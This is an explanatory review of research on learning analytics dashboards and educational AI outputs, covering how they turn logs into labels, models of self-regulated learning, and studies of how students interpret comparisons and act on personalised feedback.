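# How learners and teachers interpret, act on and answer for the outputs of educational AI

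## What do educational AI systems show their users, and what is regulation of learning?

Learning analytics means collecting and analysing data about learners, and reporting the results, to improve learning and teaching. The field held its first international conference in 2011. Its professional body, the Society for Learning Analytics Research, calls for "theoretically relevant and actionable" insights in its current definition (Takii, Liang and Ogata, *Defining the Scope of Learning Analytics*, 2025), so a figure that nobody can act on does not meet it.

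Most of the data are by-products of studying online. Schools and universities distribute materials and collect work through a learning management system, a website that logs page visits, quiz attempts and uploads along with their times. Software then turns the log into something a person can read, often a dashboard, which displays several indicators together in charts, labels or text. The learners and teachers who read this output, called end users, usually see only the finished chart or label. Developers make the choices behind it, and the institution decides whether to install the software.

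Early dashboards served teachers more than learners. Verbert, Duval and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Analytics Dashboard Applications*, compared 15 dashboards and found that four were made for learners alone. Ten tracked which documents and tools people used, nine tracked time spent, and eight tracked social interaction. Students now also talk with AI chatbots inside the learning platform, and the newest displays for teachers cover those conversations. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) explains that instructors need such displays because they often cannot see what students asked or what the chatbot answered, and nobody has time to read the full logs of a large class.

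### Kinds of output

A model output is anything a system computes and shows to a user. It may come from a large language model or a one-line rule. Outputs differ in how much inference is used to turn logged data into what the user sees.

Descriptive outputs, such as hours spent or videos watched, are closest to the logged data, but even they depend on decisions about how to measure. In *Design Principles and Impact of a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Borrella and Ponce-Cueto (2025) measured time in an online course by adding up sessions, ending each session after ten minutes without a click. Half an hour spent reading a printed chapter between two clicks would therefore add nothing to the total.

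A prediction, such as a risk of failing, comes from a model that developers have fitted to the records of earlier students. The model uses patterns that went with failure in those records to estimate a probability for the current student. Winne, in *Learning Analytics for Self-Regulated Learning*, warns against inferring causes from such predictions. A student's age or lab group may predict the outcome well, but neither directly causes it, and nobody can tell from the prediction alone whether changing the lab group would help.

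Other outputs estimate a hidden state, most often mastery of a skill, which the system has to infer from the learner's answers. One common method, Performance Factors Analysis, estimates mastery of a single skill from the number of earlier right answers (s) and wrong answers (f). It computes m = β + γs + ρf, where β reflects how easy the skill is and γ and ρ are the weights for right and wrong answers. It then converts m into the probability that the learner will answer the next question on the skill correctly, 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With invented values of β = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, a learner with four right answers and two wrong ones gets m = 0.9 and a probability of about 71%. A learner who sees a bar filled to 71% could easily mistake it for the share of the topic they have mastered. A system that shows learners such estimates of their own knowledge is called an open learner model.

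Recommendations are suggested next steps, such as going back to notes that the learner has not opened for five days. They depend on a judgement about what would help, and they often appear without the estimate or prediction behind them.

Generated explanations are the most recent addition. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Deriyeva and Paassen, 2025), a language model wrote a commentary on a learner's skill estimates and advice on how to continue in the course. Twelve people with university teaching experience rated these texts higher than explanations written by human teachers. The learners were simulated, so the ratings show what educators think of the texts but not what students would think of them.

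Many displays mix these types. For example, a designer can add the class average to a chart of hours spent, which gives the learner something to compare the hours with. This point of comparison, called the reference frame, can be the class, an earlier cohort, a goal or the learner's own past. In *Learning Analytics Dashboard Design and Evaluation to Support Student Self-Regulation*, de Vreugd, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) treat displays with such additions as a separate type, between those that only show data and those that recommend follow-up activities. Research has leaned towards the more inferential outputs. In a review of 161 articles from 2013 to 2023 on AI-powered learning analytics, Pacheco, Boude Figueredo and colleagues classed 46% as predictive, 28% as prescriptive (recommending an action) and 16% as descriptive.

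### From clicks to a label

Borrella and Ponce-Cueto turned clicks into labels with a rule simple enough to follow at every step. The rule was part of a dashboard that they built for a 14-week online course in supply chain analytics and tested in a randomised trial with 8,745 learners.

The process starts with events in the log. A lecture video counts as completed if the log holds at least one "stop" event for it. A practice problem counts as submitted once the learner gives an answer, right or wrong. Borrella and Ponce-Cueto checked eight such indicators against the final grades of earlier cohorts and kept three: videos completed, practice problems submitted and solutions looked up. They left out activity in the discussion forum because it had no significant relation to grades. Discussion therefore doesn't count toward the label, even for a learner who studies mainly by discussing the material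 with others.

The rule then compares the share of available activities of one type that the learner has completed with the share of weeks between enrolment and the final exam that have passed. The learner is ahead if the share of activities is larger, on target if the two shares are equal, and behind if the share of activities is smaller.

Suppose a learner is five weeks into a 14-week course and has done 12 of its 40 quizzes. The learner is "behind" because 36% of the time has passed (5/14) but only 30% of the quizzes are done (12/40). The dashboard that Borrella and Ponce-Cueto designed uses this label to select a message from a prepared bank. One message for this case reads "You're a bit behind but you can still make it!" and comes with advice to prioritize the lecture videos and the practice problems at the end of each unit.

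The arithmetic is correct, but the label is coarse. Fourteen quizzes would make 35%, which is behind, and 15 would make 37.5%, which is ahead, so no number of quizzes could put this learner exactly on target in week five. In practice, the rule would need some tolerance around the target. The label also doesn't show the size of the gap, so a learner with 14 quizzes and a learner with none are both "behind". Nor does it show when the work was done. A learner who completes 12 quizzes in the first week and none for the next month gets the same label as one who spreads them out at two or three a week. If the course has several types of activity, a learner can be ahead on videos and behind on quizzes, and someone has to decide which comparison the label should reflect.

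The log misses some relevant activity, such as work the learner may have done on paper with the textbook. Winne points out that a question mark in a margin is quite good evidence of self-monitoring, since it suggests that the reader noticed a gap and meant to come back to it, but collecting such marks takes enormous labour. Online records are also incomplete, because the log entry for a downloaded file doesn't show whether anybody studied it. The rule also doesn't account for what the learner already knew or wanted from the course. Anyone could follow this course for free without seeking a certificate, and a person who enrolled for only two of the five modules has not fallen behind by skipping the other three.

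Takii and colleagues divide learning analytics into four steps: an observation (the logged event), an experience built from it (attempting a quiz), a state of the learner (knowledge, engagement), and an inference that the system reports. The state is unobservable, and the same observation fits several states. A video plays whether or not the viewer is concentrating, and a right answer can come from rote memory. The pacing rule doesn't estimate the learner's knowledge at all. "Behind" describes only quizzes and a calendar, so a reader who takes it as a statement about understanding is adding their own inference.

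### Self-regulated learning and the COPES model

What a learner does with such a label depends on how they manage their study. Self-regulated learning is a learner's own planning, monitoring, evaluation and adjustment of their study. Panadero (2017), in *A Review of Self-regulated Learning*, compares six models of it. One widely used model, by the psychologist Barry Zimmerman, has three phases. In forethought, the learner analyses the task and sets goals; in performance, they carry out and monitor their strategies; and in self-reflection, they judge the result and decide what to do next. Nadine, Junus and colleagues (2026) review dashboards in *Features and Strategies of Adaptive Learning Analytics Dashboards for Supporting Self-Regulated Learning*. They take only the sequence of the process from Zimmerman, and map the dashboards' features to three components of Pintrich's model: metacognition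 (awareness of one's own thinking), motivation and behaviour.

Philip Winne and Allyson Hadwin proposed a four-phase model in 1998. Learners first work out what the task is and what resources and constraints apply. Next, they set goals and make a plan. They then do the work, making small corrections along the way. Finally, they make larger changes, either to the current task or to how they will approach the next one. The order is loose, and learners can return to any phase. McCardle and Hadwin stress in *Using multiple, contextualized data sources to measure learners' perceptions* (2015) that misreading the task at the start distorts everything after it, because the learner then monitors progress towards the wrong goal.

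Winne and Hadwin's model also describes what happens in each phase in terms of conditions, operations, products, evaluations and standards (COPES). The table applies these terms to the learner from the pacing example, with invented details.

| Element | Meaning | The learner in week five | What the dashboard adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Circumstances and beliefs that affect the work | A full-time job; nine weeks left; a view of their own ability | A countdown to the exam |
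| Operations | What the learner does with information | Reading, making notes, attempting quizzes | Advice to put videos and practice problems first |
| Products | What the operations produce | Notes, 12 submitted quizzes, some understanding | A count of the quizzes |
| Evaluations | Comparisons of products with standards | "I understand everything so far" | "Behind" |
| Standards | What counts as good enough | Understand each module before starting the next | 36% of activities done by week five |

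The display enters the cycle mainly as an external evaluation, based on a standard that the designer chose. Here it conflicts with a judgement the learner has already made using a different standard. Either judgement could be the better one. Learners' self-assessments are often biased, which is a large part of the case for dashboards, but the pacing rule does not measure the understanding that this learner cares about. Once the learner has read the label, it becomes one of the conditions for whatever they do next.

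Sensemaking happens after a learner sees a label and before they act on it. It involves noticing something in a display, explaining it from what one already knows, and deciding what it calls for. Winne's list of internal conditions includes a disposition to take slow progress as a sign of low ability. A learner with that disposition would see "behind" as a reason to consider dropping the course, while another learner would see it as a reason to put in more effort, such as by keeping Saturday free to study.

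Winne insists that learners always have a choice in this, and that analytics are therefore "recommendations, not dictates". Even a learner who complies because they feel they must has weighed the consequences of refusing. He adds that self-regulation becomes visible only when a learner changes something, so studying it requires data over time. But a learner may weigh the label, conclude that the work on paper makes up for the missing quizzes and carry on as before. This is a considered decision, yet the log looks the same as if the learner had never opened the dashboard.

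### Regulation with other people

Much learning happens with other people, and researchers distinguish two further forms of regulation. Co-regulation is help, such as a prompt or guidance, that one person gives to support another's regulation of learning. *Social Regulation of Learning* (Hampton, Glazer and colleagues, 2025), a primer for teachers, gives the example of a student who keeps watching the group at the next table. A teammate prompts the student a few times to attend to their own group's work. The support is temporary and is meant to help the student soon manage without it.

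In socially shared regulation, group members together set goals for their common work, monitor it and adjust it. In the primer's example, a group discovers a problem in what it has produced. The members stay calm, discuss what went wrong and plan a repair together, without the teacher stepping in. *Human and artificial intelligence collaboration for socially shared regulation in learning* (Järvelä, Nguyen and Hadwin, 2023) applies the four phases of the individual model to groups. Members negotiate a shared view of the task, agree on goals and plans, coordinate the work, and adapt based on their shared experience. Hampton and colleagues require balanced participation from all members, so a group in which one student reads the feedback and hands out the jobs is closer to co-regulation.

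Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as co-regulation. *Dynamic Interplay between Modes of Regulation During Motivationally Challenging Episodes in Collaboration* (Bakhtiar and Hadwin, 2020) uses the term more broadly, for influence that can come from one person, several people, a tool or the task itself, and that can support or hinder regulation. The study compared two student groups that had similarly severe problems with motivation but judged their teamwork very differently afterwards, and it found both effects. Under this definition, an automatic message telling a learner to catch up counts as co-regulation, whereas under the narrower one, co-regulation begins when a teacher sees the "behind" label and asks the learner how they are planning their week. The narrower definition is useful for research on dashboards because it separates the effect of a message from the effect of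 a person who has read it. Co-regulation can be a hindrance under either definition, because a teacher can also discourage a student by passing on a label.

Shared regulation is the hardest of the three forms to detect. Hampton and colleagues note that in a group that works well, it blends into the work and shows mainly when something goes wrong. Logs of each member's clicks are poor evidence of it.

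### From display to learning

Dashboard designers hope for a sequence of events. Verbert and colleagues divided it into awareness of the data, reflection (asking questions about the data), sensemaking (which they use narrowly to mean answering those questions) and impact (a new understanding or a change in behaviour). Dividing it slightly differently, into display, reading, intention, action and learning, helps when weighing evidence. For example, the system displays the word "behind". The learner reads it as a comment on their pace, intends to do five quizzes on Saturday, does them, and knows more afterwards.

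This sequence can fail at any step. The learner may never open the dashboard, or may take "behind" as a judgement of their ability. They may also read it correctly but not know what to do. Nadine and colleagues observe that not all students can work out a suitable action from a display of their data. De Vreugd and colleagues interviewed 16 students who had used a dashboard at a Dutch university. It helped the students appraise their study behaviour, but what they changed afterwards varied.

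What people plan to do, or say they did, is weak evidence of what they actually do. McCardle and Hadwin cite earlier research by Winne and Dianne Jamieson-Noel in which students reported using more study tactics than the software had traced. McCardle and Hadwin still defend self-reports, arguing that learners act on their own perceptions even when these are wrong. That is a good reason to ask students what they understood or plan to do, but their answers are not a record of what they did.

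Learners may also act on what a system shows them without learning more. Winne imagines a learner who receives analytics about scheduling, then starts assignments earlier and spends more time on them, but whose achievement stays the same. He asks whether that counts as a benefit. Under the pacing rule, the learner in the example would move from 12 quizzes to 15, and from "behind" to "ahead", by guessing carelessly on three quizzes and submitting them in five minutes.

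For these reasons, a study of one link does not establish the next. A test of whether students can read a chart measures only reading, and a count of logins after a warning measures only action. It is also unsafe to infer earlier links from later ones. An experiment that compares the grades of students with and without a dashboard can show whether offering it made a difference. If the grades do not differ, however, the result alone cannot show whether nobody opened the dashboard or students read it, followed it and gained nothing. The output itself may also be wrong. A learner who follows a wrong output is over-relying on it, while one who rejects a correct output is under-relying.

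Few studies reach the end of the sequence. Verbert and colleagues compared 15 early dashboards. Researchers had tried ten of the 15 with teachers or learners, and had examined effectiveness or potential impact for four. A decade later, *A LAK of Direction* (Motz, Bergner and colleagues, 2023) reviewed articles from the field's main conference and journal for 2020 to 2022. It found that 71.1% included no measure of learning and 89.0% involved no attempt to intervene in the learning environment.

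## How do students read a display about themselves?

Researchers can study how students read a dashboard by asking them to think aloud while they look at it. This reveals students' interpretations as they form, including the parts they would leave out of a questionnaire. Corrin and de Barba (2014), in *Exploring students’ interpretation of feedback delivered through learning analytics dashboards*, used this method with 28 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne.

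### The Melbourne interviews

Fourteen of the students were taking first-year Biology, ten second-year Japanese, and four a first-year subject called Environments. At the start of the semester, they filled in a survey about their motives and goals. In week seven, each of them saw a dashboard showing their marks, their results on practice work, and how often they had opened the course site. Where possible, Corrin and de Barba put the class average next to the student's own figure. The students said how they interpreted the display and what they would do about it.

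Most of the 28 students could interpret this kind of feedback, at least in the sense that the data led them to reflect on their work. University teachers in earlier research had doubted that students could do so. One Biology student said that lectures and tutorials suited them better than the online quizzes, which they tended to "breeze through". Most students could also name something to do next. Some plans were vague, such as working harder, while one student intended to revise practicals for at least half an hour every night. Another did not know what to do and wanted to ask the tutors. A few planned no change because they were satisfied with their results.

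The dashboard had a space for every activity in the semester, so work a student had not done showed up as a blank. Several students discovered tasks this way that they had forgotten or never known about. Some Biology students, for instance, had been unaware of a set of optional introductory activities. Showing students what they had missed may be the most dependable benefit in the study, since noticing a blank space takes very little interpretation.

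The class average caused more trouble. Many students commented on it first. Several who had said they were aiming for an H1, the highest grade, were satisfied to see that they were slightly above average. Corrin and de Barba point out that a mark just above average might not earn an H1. Suppose the top grade starts at 80, the class average is 68, and a student has 71 on work that makes up half of the final mark. A chart of marks against the class average would show the student ahead, but it would not show that they need to average 89 on the remaining work to finish on 80.

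Several students also said that they would use the course site more, but could not explain how this would improve their learning. One Environments student rarely opened it because they had copied the assessments and deadlines into their own notes, but still felt that more visits would help their performance.

These results were preliminary, and Corrin and de Barba did not score the students' readings as right or wrong. Their finding that most students could interpret the data is therefore based on how thoughtfully the students talked. The finding also covers only what students said they would do.

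### Three reading errors

The students who settled for an above-average mark made a different mistake from the student who wanted to visit the site more often, though all of them could read a chart. It helps to separate three errors because each calls for a different remedy.

Students can misread the chart itself, for example by mistaking the class average for their own mark. *From students with love* (Jivet, Scheffel and colleagues, 2020) presents a mock-up deliberately designed to invite such mistakes, for use in teaching courses on learning analytics. Its progress bars had three shades of blue that no legend explained, and grey segments that seemed related to predictions elsewhere on the screen, though nothing confirmed this. Clearer labels and scales would prevent most of these mistakes.

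Students can also read a number correctly but misjudge what it measures, for example by treating visits to a course site as a measure of studying. In *Exploring critical factors of the perceived usefulness of a learning analytics dashboard*, Rets, Herodotou and colleagues (2021) showed distance learners at the Open University in the UK a graph of their weekly "engagement", measured by their mouse clicks on the course website. Making the graph easier to read would not help a student who did not know that the line counted clicks. *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* (2025) describes dashboards as a "black box" because students often do not understand how a system collects and analyses the data or why it recommends something.

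The remaining error is drawing the wrong lesson for one's goal. The H1 students read the chart correctly and knew what a mark was, but their satisfaction did not fit their aim. The same reaction would have been reasonable in a student who only wanted to pass. An observer cannot detect this error without knowing the student's goal, which Corrin and de Barba knew only because the students had told them which grade they wanted.

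A test of whether students can read graphs detects only the first of these mistakes. Skill with graphs may even have a drawback, since a 2019 study by Aguilar and Baek, cited by Jivet and colleagues, suggested that college students who read graphs better might not seek help when they need it. *A shared lens around sensemaking in learning analytics* argues that studies in the field have no coherent account of sensemaking and mix theories that differ in their basic assumptions. When a study reports that students "made sense of" their data, it is therefore worth checking which of the three errors the researchers could have noticed.

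### What the figure is compared with

How a student reads a mark of 71 depends on what it is compared with. It is good next to a class average of 68, disappointing next to the student's own earlier 78, and too low next to a goal of 80. *The role of reference frames in learners’ internal feedback generation* uses the term internal feedback for the new knowledge that learners generate when they compare what they know with reference information. The designer who chooses the reference frame strongly influences which comparison learners make, and therefore what they conclude.

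Lim, Dawson and colleagues compared reference frames in a 2019 think-aloud study. As Jivet and colleagues summarise it, students looked at dashboards that set a learner's figures against the learner's own record, the course or peers. They gave six kinds of reason for preferring one graph to another: it was easy to understand, broke the information down, showed trends, made comparison easier, looked good or seemed accurate. Only some of these reasons concern the reference frame, so a preference for a graph is weak evidence of a preference for its frame. For example, a student may prefer a graph of their own progress because it shows a trend or looks tidier. Lim and colleagues also found that students' initial self-regulation did not influence their emotional reactions to the dashboards or how motivating the dashboards were.

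Jivet and colleagues studied how learners' goals affect the way they read a display. They began with 23 people taking courses on learning analytics, including instructional designers and master's students in education. Each evaluated the flawed mock-up twice, once as a learner who wanted to master the topic and once as one who only wanted to pass. In the mastery role, they treated grades as a sign of how much they had learned, and some found the predictions discouraging. In the passing role, they used grades to see how far they were from a requirement and mostly ignored the predictions. One participant in this role wanted to know the average time each activity took so they could finish on time.

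From these answers, Jivet and colleagues listed 26 dashboard elements. They asked 247 first- and second-year computing students at a Dutch university of applied sciences to rate how relevant each element was for judging their performance and deciding what to do next. They randomly assigned each student one of the two goals to imagine. The table gives average ratings for some of the elements, on a scale from 1 (extremely irrelevant) to 5 (extremely relevant).

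| Element | Goal: master the topic | Goal: pass the course |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for passing | 4.46 | 4.59 |
| Overall grade | 4.38 | 4.52 |
| Comparison with own past performance | 4.05 | 3.81 |
| Comparison with own goals | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Comparison with the maximum possible activities | 3.81 | 3.56 |
| Explanation of how information is calculated | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| Comparison with other students | 3.17 | 2.89 |

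Comparison with other students ranked last of the 26 elements under both goals, although an earlier review by Jivet and colleagues had found that it was the most common reference frame in existing dashboards. Explanations of how the system calculates its figures got middling ratings. Publishing the formula may therefore not be enough to correct misjudged indicators, because many students may never open the explanation.

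A factor analysis, which finds items that people tend to rate alike, produced three usable groups: transparency of design, reference frames and support for action. Students with the mastery goal rated the reference-frame group somewhat higher than those with the passing goal (3.79 against 3.61), but ratings of the other two groups did not clearly differ by goal. The label "reference frames" is a little misleading, because the group included predictions and counts of completed activities but not comparison with other students, which Jivet and colleagues had removed before the analysis for statistical reasons. The result therefore does not show that learners who want to master a topic care more about how their classmates are doing.

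Self-regulation skills, which the students reported in a questionnaire, were more consistently related to the ratings. Each additional point on the five-point skills score was associated with ratings that were 0.41 points higher for reference frames, 0.39 for support for action and 0.29 for transparency. Jivet and colleagues worry that dashboards could widen the gap between students, because those who already manage their study well also find these features most useful. This is plausible, but the relationship is modest, as skills and goal together explained only 5% to 13% of the variation in the ratings. Part of the relationship could also come from students who tick high numbers on any questionnaire.

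The study's implications for how students read a dashboard are less clear. The data on the mock-up were fictional, the goals were assigned, and students could fill in the survey without inspecting a dashboard. The survey measured which features students believed they would want. This may be why self-regulation mattered here but not in the study by Lim and colleagues, who looked at how students reacted to particular displays.

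Students also have to believe a figure before they compare it with anything. *Student Sensemaking of Learning Analytics Dashboard Interventions in Higher Education* (2019) reports focus groups with 81 undergraduates at a large US public university, who discussed scenarios based on current and possible future dashboards. How they interpreted the dashboards depended on whether the data were relevant, accurate and placed in context. It also depended on their trust in the data, especially predictions, and in their relationships with other people, especially faculty. A student who distrusts the university may therefore dismiss a chart even after reading it correctly.

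### Emotion and identity

Students in these studies often judged themselves as much as their data. Bennett and Folley (2018), in *Dashboard literacy*, interviewed 24 final-year education students at one UK university about dashboards that showed their real results. These included a recent assignment mark, their position in the cohort, their attendance, and an "on-track" score for the class of degree they were heading for. In British universities the top class is a first, followed by an upper second (2:1) and a lower second (2:2).

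Bennett and Folley analysed the interviews using Paul Sutton's 2012 account of feedback literacy, the ability to use feedback, which he divides into three dimensions. Knowing means understanding what the feedback indicates about one's work and how to improve it. Becoming, which Sutton also calls being, concerns how students invest their identity in academic work, including whether they feel able and worthy to achieve the degree. Acting means reading the feedback, thinking about it and doing something as a result. Bennett and Folley argue that students need a similar literacy to use dashboards, and that it is more than a technical skill.

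Students had to interpret coloured flags, which the researchers had set to green for marks of 60% and above, amber for 50 to 59% and red for anything lower. Green therefore covered both a first and an upper second. Jasmin (all names are pseudonyms) wanted a first, so she could not tell from a green flag whether she was on course for it. She also pointed out that a lower second, which the display marked amber, would be an incredible result for some people. Many participants wanted to change the thresholds to match their own aims, but Marcia was happy for someone else to set them because she would "just [set it] too low" herself.

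The reactions that Bennett and Folley group under "becoming" were often strong, and students with higher marks did not always react more positively. Justine's 75% was the 15th-highest mark in a cohort of 178. She had thought she had "maxed out", and learning that 14 people had done better took away some of her elation. Ingrid came 168th and was not very bothered. She already knew her grade was low, and she remembered her mother telling her as a child that it did not matter if Helen had done worse, "because you're not Helen". Claire, who was 25th with 71%, liked knowing her position because it told her whether she was on the right track.

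Justine made none of the three reading errors. She read the chart correctly, knew what a rank was, and drew no obviously wrong conclusion, but the display still left her feeling worse about an excellent mark. A clearer display would not have prevented this, and might have disappointed her more.

Most of the students felt more motivated. Marcia had always expected an upper second or a first, and was alarmed when the dashboard suggested a lower second. She decided to take a month off paid work to concentrate on her dissertation. Ingrid felt sad about marks from previous years because she could no longer change them. Many students concentrated on errors in their attendance records and wanted to correct them. Bennett and Folley regard this as a distraction from the academic parts of the dashboard, which seems a little harsh. The American focus groups also linked sensemaking to accuracy, and a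 student who finds one wrong number has a good reason to check the others.

The students interviewed probably had a gentler experience of the display than most students would. Bennett and Folley explained how they had calculated the on-track score, discussed how each student could raise it, and deliberately steered the conversation towards positive outcomes. Students valued this. A student who opens the same page alone sees the rank without that conversation.

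### The argument over peer comparison

Much of the evidence against peer comparison comes from asking students what they want. The Dutch students ranked it last. The 21 distance learners whom Rets and colleagues interviewed preferred study recommendations, and placed peer comparison among the least useful features unless qualitative information came with it. In a more recent workshop, described in *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025), students and teachers tried a dashboard for English language arts classes that reports on readers' eye movements. They completed tasks that tested whether they could use and interpret it, then gave feedback. The students overwhelmingly preferred to see their own progress over time rather than data about the class. The designers also concluded from the workshop that a display of data this unfamiliar should guide people towards an interpretation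 instead of leaving them to decode it.

Not all students share these preferences. Rets and colleagues cite Australian focus groups in which students generally welcomed the chance to compare themselves with others but had mixed feelings about alerts about their standing. In another study they cite, students who disliked a comparative display tended to care more about the subject than about competing. Jivet and colleagues suggest that national culture may matter too, because much of the research that supports comparison comes from countries that score higher than the Netherlands on a measure of competitiveness. They present this as an early hypothesis, which their study did not test.

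The samples also leave out many of the students for whom the question matters most. Only 3.1% of the learners invited to the Open University interviews agreed to take part, and two thirds of those interviewed went on to pass with distinction, compared with 14% of the whole course. Students who are doing well are also more likely to look at a dashboard. In a Belgian study that Rets and colleagues describe, 56.3% of students with very good progress clicked through from an invitation to the dashboard, compared with 34.8% of those with low progress. Researchers therefore know rather little about how a failing student reads a comparison with the class.

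The strongest argument for comparison is that students may benefit from it even if they do not enjoy it. *Social comparison in learning analytics dashboard supporting motivation and academic achievement* reports two randomised trials in university courses. The dashboard showed students their current and predicted performance next to that of peers who were aiming for a similar grade. The researchers chose these peers so that most comparisons would be with people doing slightly better. Achievement rose, as did extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards such as grades.

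Unlike a class average, this design compares a student who wants the top grade with others who want it too, so the student cannot take comfort in being ahead of people who only want to pass. That difference bears directly on the Melbourne students. The comparison is still with peers, but it also gives information about the goal. Some of the disagreement over peer comparison may therefore be about badly chosen peers. Better-chosen peers would not have helped Justine, however, because knowing that a few people were ahead of her spoiled her pleasure.

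Records of student activity suggest that seeing a comparison can lead some students to participate more and others less. Hatala and Nazeri (2024), in *Associations between Students’ Standing Seen in Learning Analytics Dashboards and Their Following Learning Behaviours*, analysed 28,290 actions by 896 students in 21 online discussions. The students had seen one of three displays, which showed a class average, a leaderboard or the quality of their messages. Those who saw themselves below the reference point were more likely to post afterwards. Those who saw themselves above it posted less, although they were more engaged with the discussion. This fits the idea that students relax once they are ahead of the class, but it is a correlation, and students who have already contributed a great deal may have less left to add.

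Bennett and Folley recommend making comparison optional and letting students choose whom they are compared with, such as the average or the highest performers. Justine would then not have had to see her rank, which she did not want, and Claire could still have seen hers, which she found useful. A student aiming for the top grade could also choose to be compared with the class average, and stop worrying at 71.

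## What do students do next, and are they regulating their own learning?

Designers have mostly built dashboards to make students aware of their own behaviour, expecting students who notice a problem to fix it. SoLAR's *Designing dashboards to help students take action* challenges this expectation. The 247 Dutch students whom Jivet and colleagues surveyed wanted help with the next step, and many of the features they requested would not have made the charts easier to read. Some of Corrin and de Barba's students in Melbourne also wanted help with the next step.

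### What students planned after personalised feedback

*Exploring Learners' Self-reflection and Intended Actions After Consulting Learning Analytics Dashboards* (Giorgashvili, Jivet and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more specific feedback changes students' plans. The randomised study took place in an online course on digital media in teaching for first-semester student teachers at two German universities. The dashboard covered four aspects of self-regulated learning: planning, elaboration (linking new material to prior knowledge), control (checking one's work) and regulation (returning to the material after seeing quiz solutions).

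The software calculated a score for each aspect from the students' clicks. The planning score was based on visits to the assignment pages and the time between first opening an assignment and its deadline. The control score was based on whether students returned to the learning materials during a quiz, used the digital notepad and checked their answers before submitting.

Students in the treatment group saw their own scores, a comment on those scores and hints for improvement. One student received praise for linking new content to earlier knowledge, but also a remark about "little planning behaviour". The control group saw the cohort's average scores and a generic text, with no recommendations. Both groups then wrote what they wanted to pay more attention to and what they would change. Three coders recorded which topics each response mentioned.

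The analysis covers the 417 students who wrote a text after each of three learning units. Of these, 223 had received personalised feedback (669 texts) and 194 had received generic feedback (582 texts). The table shows how many texts mentioned some of the topics.

| Topic | Personalised feedback (669 texts) | Generic feedback (582 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking quiz answers | 311 (46%) | 95 (16%) |
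| Linking new material to existing knowledge | 161 (24%) | 97 (17%) |
| Switching between materials | 114 (17%) | 8 (1%) |
| Working through the course content | 94 (14%) | 194 (33%) |
| Planning study time | 173 (26%) | 275 (47%) |
| Reflecting on one's own performance | 100 (15%) | 139 (24%) |
| Concentrating better | 8 (1%) | 77 (13%) |

Giorgashvili and colleagues suggest that students are willing to follow concrete advice, and that their plans are more abstract without it. Students in the control group did often intend just to get through the content faster or with more focus. But the rise in checking and the fall in planning also closely match the dashboard's advice.

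The personalised feedback drew on eight hints. "Try to review your answers several times before you submit the test" appeared on 609 of the 669 occasions when a student in the treatment group received feedback, so the feedback was less personal than its name suggests. The only hint about time, which was to start the unit much earlier, appeared on 37. The students may have been writing about the advice on their screens, which rarely concerned planning, so their texts do not show that personalised feedback made them worse planners.

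However, Giorgashvili and colleagues suggest that personalised feedback may have drawn students' attention away from other important parts of learning. Concentration is one example. The dashboard's scores came from clicks on course pages and quizzes, so it had no hint for a student who kept picking up their phone. In the control group, 38 texts mentioned reducing distractions, compared with one in the treatment group.

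Students often repeated the particular hint they had seen. The odds of mentioning answer-checking were 2.53 times as high among students who had received the hint about reviewing answers. The odds ratio was 3.29 for mentioning note-taking after a hint to consult one's notes during the quiz, and 6.98 for mentioning reading the assignment instructions after a hint to follow them. These odds ratios sound larger than the differences in probability behind them. If 30% of students would have mentioned checking their answers without the hint, multiplying the odds by 2.53 raises this to 52%, less than double.

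The ratios are also less secure than the comparison between the two groups. Giorgashvili and colleagues assigned the type of feedback at random, but each student's past behaviour determined which hints appeared. The paper reports that the hint to follow instructions raised the odds of mentioning planning by a factor of 2.46, but the regression coefficient it gives, 0.14, corresponds to a factor of only 1.15. The hint to start earlier had no significant reported link with planning, though it appeared too rarely for a good test.

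None of this measures what students did. The writing task was part of the course, and a student could complete it by paraphrasing the hint above the text box. Despite its title, the later journal article *From Reflection to Action* (Giorgashvili, Jivet and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same 1,251 texts and so covers only planned changes. It adds that students included more of the suggested changes in their texts when they found the feedback helpful. This could mean that helpful feedback persuades students, or that students find feedback helpful when it suggests what they already had in mind.

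### What students did

The hint counts from the German course offer some indirect evidence about behaviour, because low scores in the log triggered the hints. Of the 223 students in the treatment group, 203 received a hint to go back to the learning resources during the quiz after the first unit, and 106 received it after the third. The number advised to switch between resources more often fell from 199 to 81. Both declines are consistent with many students following the advice. But the number who received the hint about reviewing answers rose from 190 to 211, even though checking answers was the strategy the group mentioned most. Either the students did not do what they had written, or they did it in a way that did not raise their score enough. The units also differed in content, and Giorgashvili and colleagues do not report how often the control group would have triggered the same hints,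 so the counts can't show whether students followed the advice.

Better evidence comes from experiments that compare activity records. In a first-year programming course, researchers randomly offered half of 556 students a dashboard and a weekly email with a link to it. The dashboard showed their progress online, their predicted grade and chance of passing, and their results next to those of the whole cohort. The offer improved how students worked in the online environment but not their exam results. The weekly email may have prompted some of the extra activity, regardless of what the dashboard showed.

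Prompts that appear while a student is working can also change what the student does next. In *How do students learn with real-time personalized scaffolds*, 30 university students received prompts based on their learning process during a 45-minute task, while 29 worked without any. The records showed that the prompts affected students' later behaviour, but more frequent planning, monitoring and similar activities were not by themselves associated with better essays. Only students' interaction with the prompts correlated with essay performance. A student can open a planning tool five times without making a useful plan, so counting such actions is a poor way to measure how well they regulate their learning.

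Many students ignore prompts or use them in ways the designers did not intend. In Bannert and Mengelkamp (2013), about half of the students complied poorly with prompts to monitor and control their learning. *Analytics of scaffold compliance for self-regulated learning* found that students in a timed online assessment engaged with personalised prompts reasonably well overall, but that their compliance rose and fell during the task. It would therefore be a mistake to divide students permanently into those who follow advice and those who do not.

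The effects of help can also take time to appear. *The impact of on-demand metacognitive help on effortful behaviour* (2021) followed learners through several rounds of self-assessment with an optional visual display about the tasks. Using the display led to changes in effort, mostly in the third and fourth phases, so a study that stopped after the first round could have missed most of the effect. The researchers estimated effort partly from response times, but a learner who takes two minutes over a question may be thinking hard or doing something else.

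The Utrecht research followed students from looking at a dashboard to setting goals and then changing how they studied. Some degree programmes asked students to use the dashboard before talking to a tutor. De Vreugd and colleagues suggest that the dashboard's impact on behaviour varied because students had not taken up the activities meant to help them prepare their next steps.

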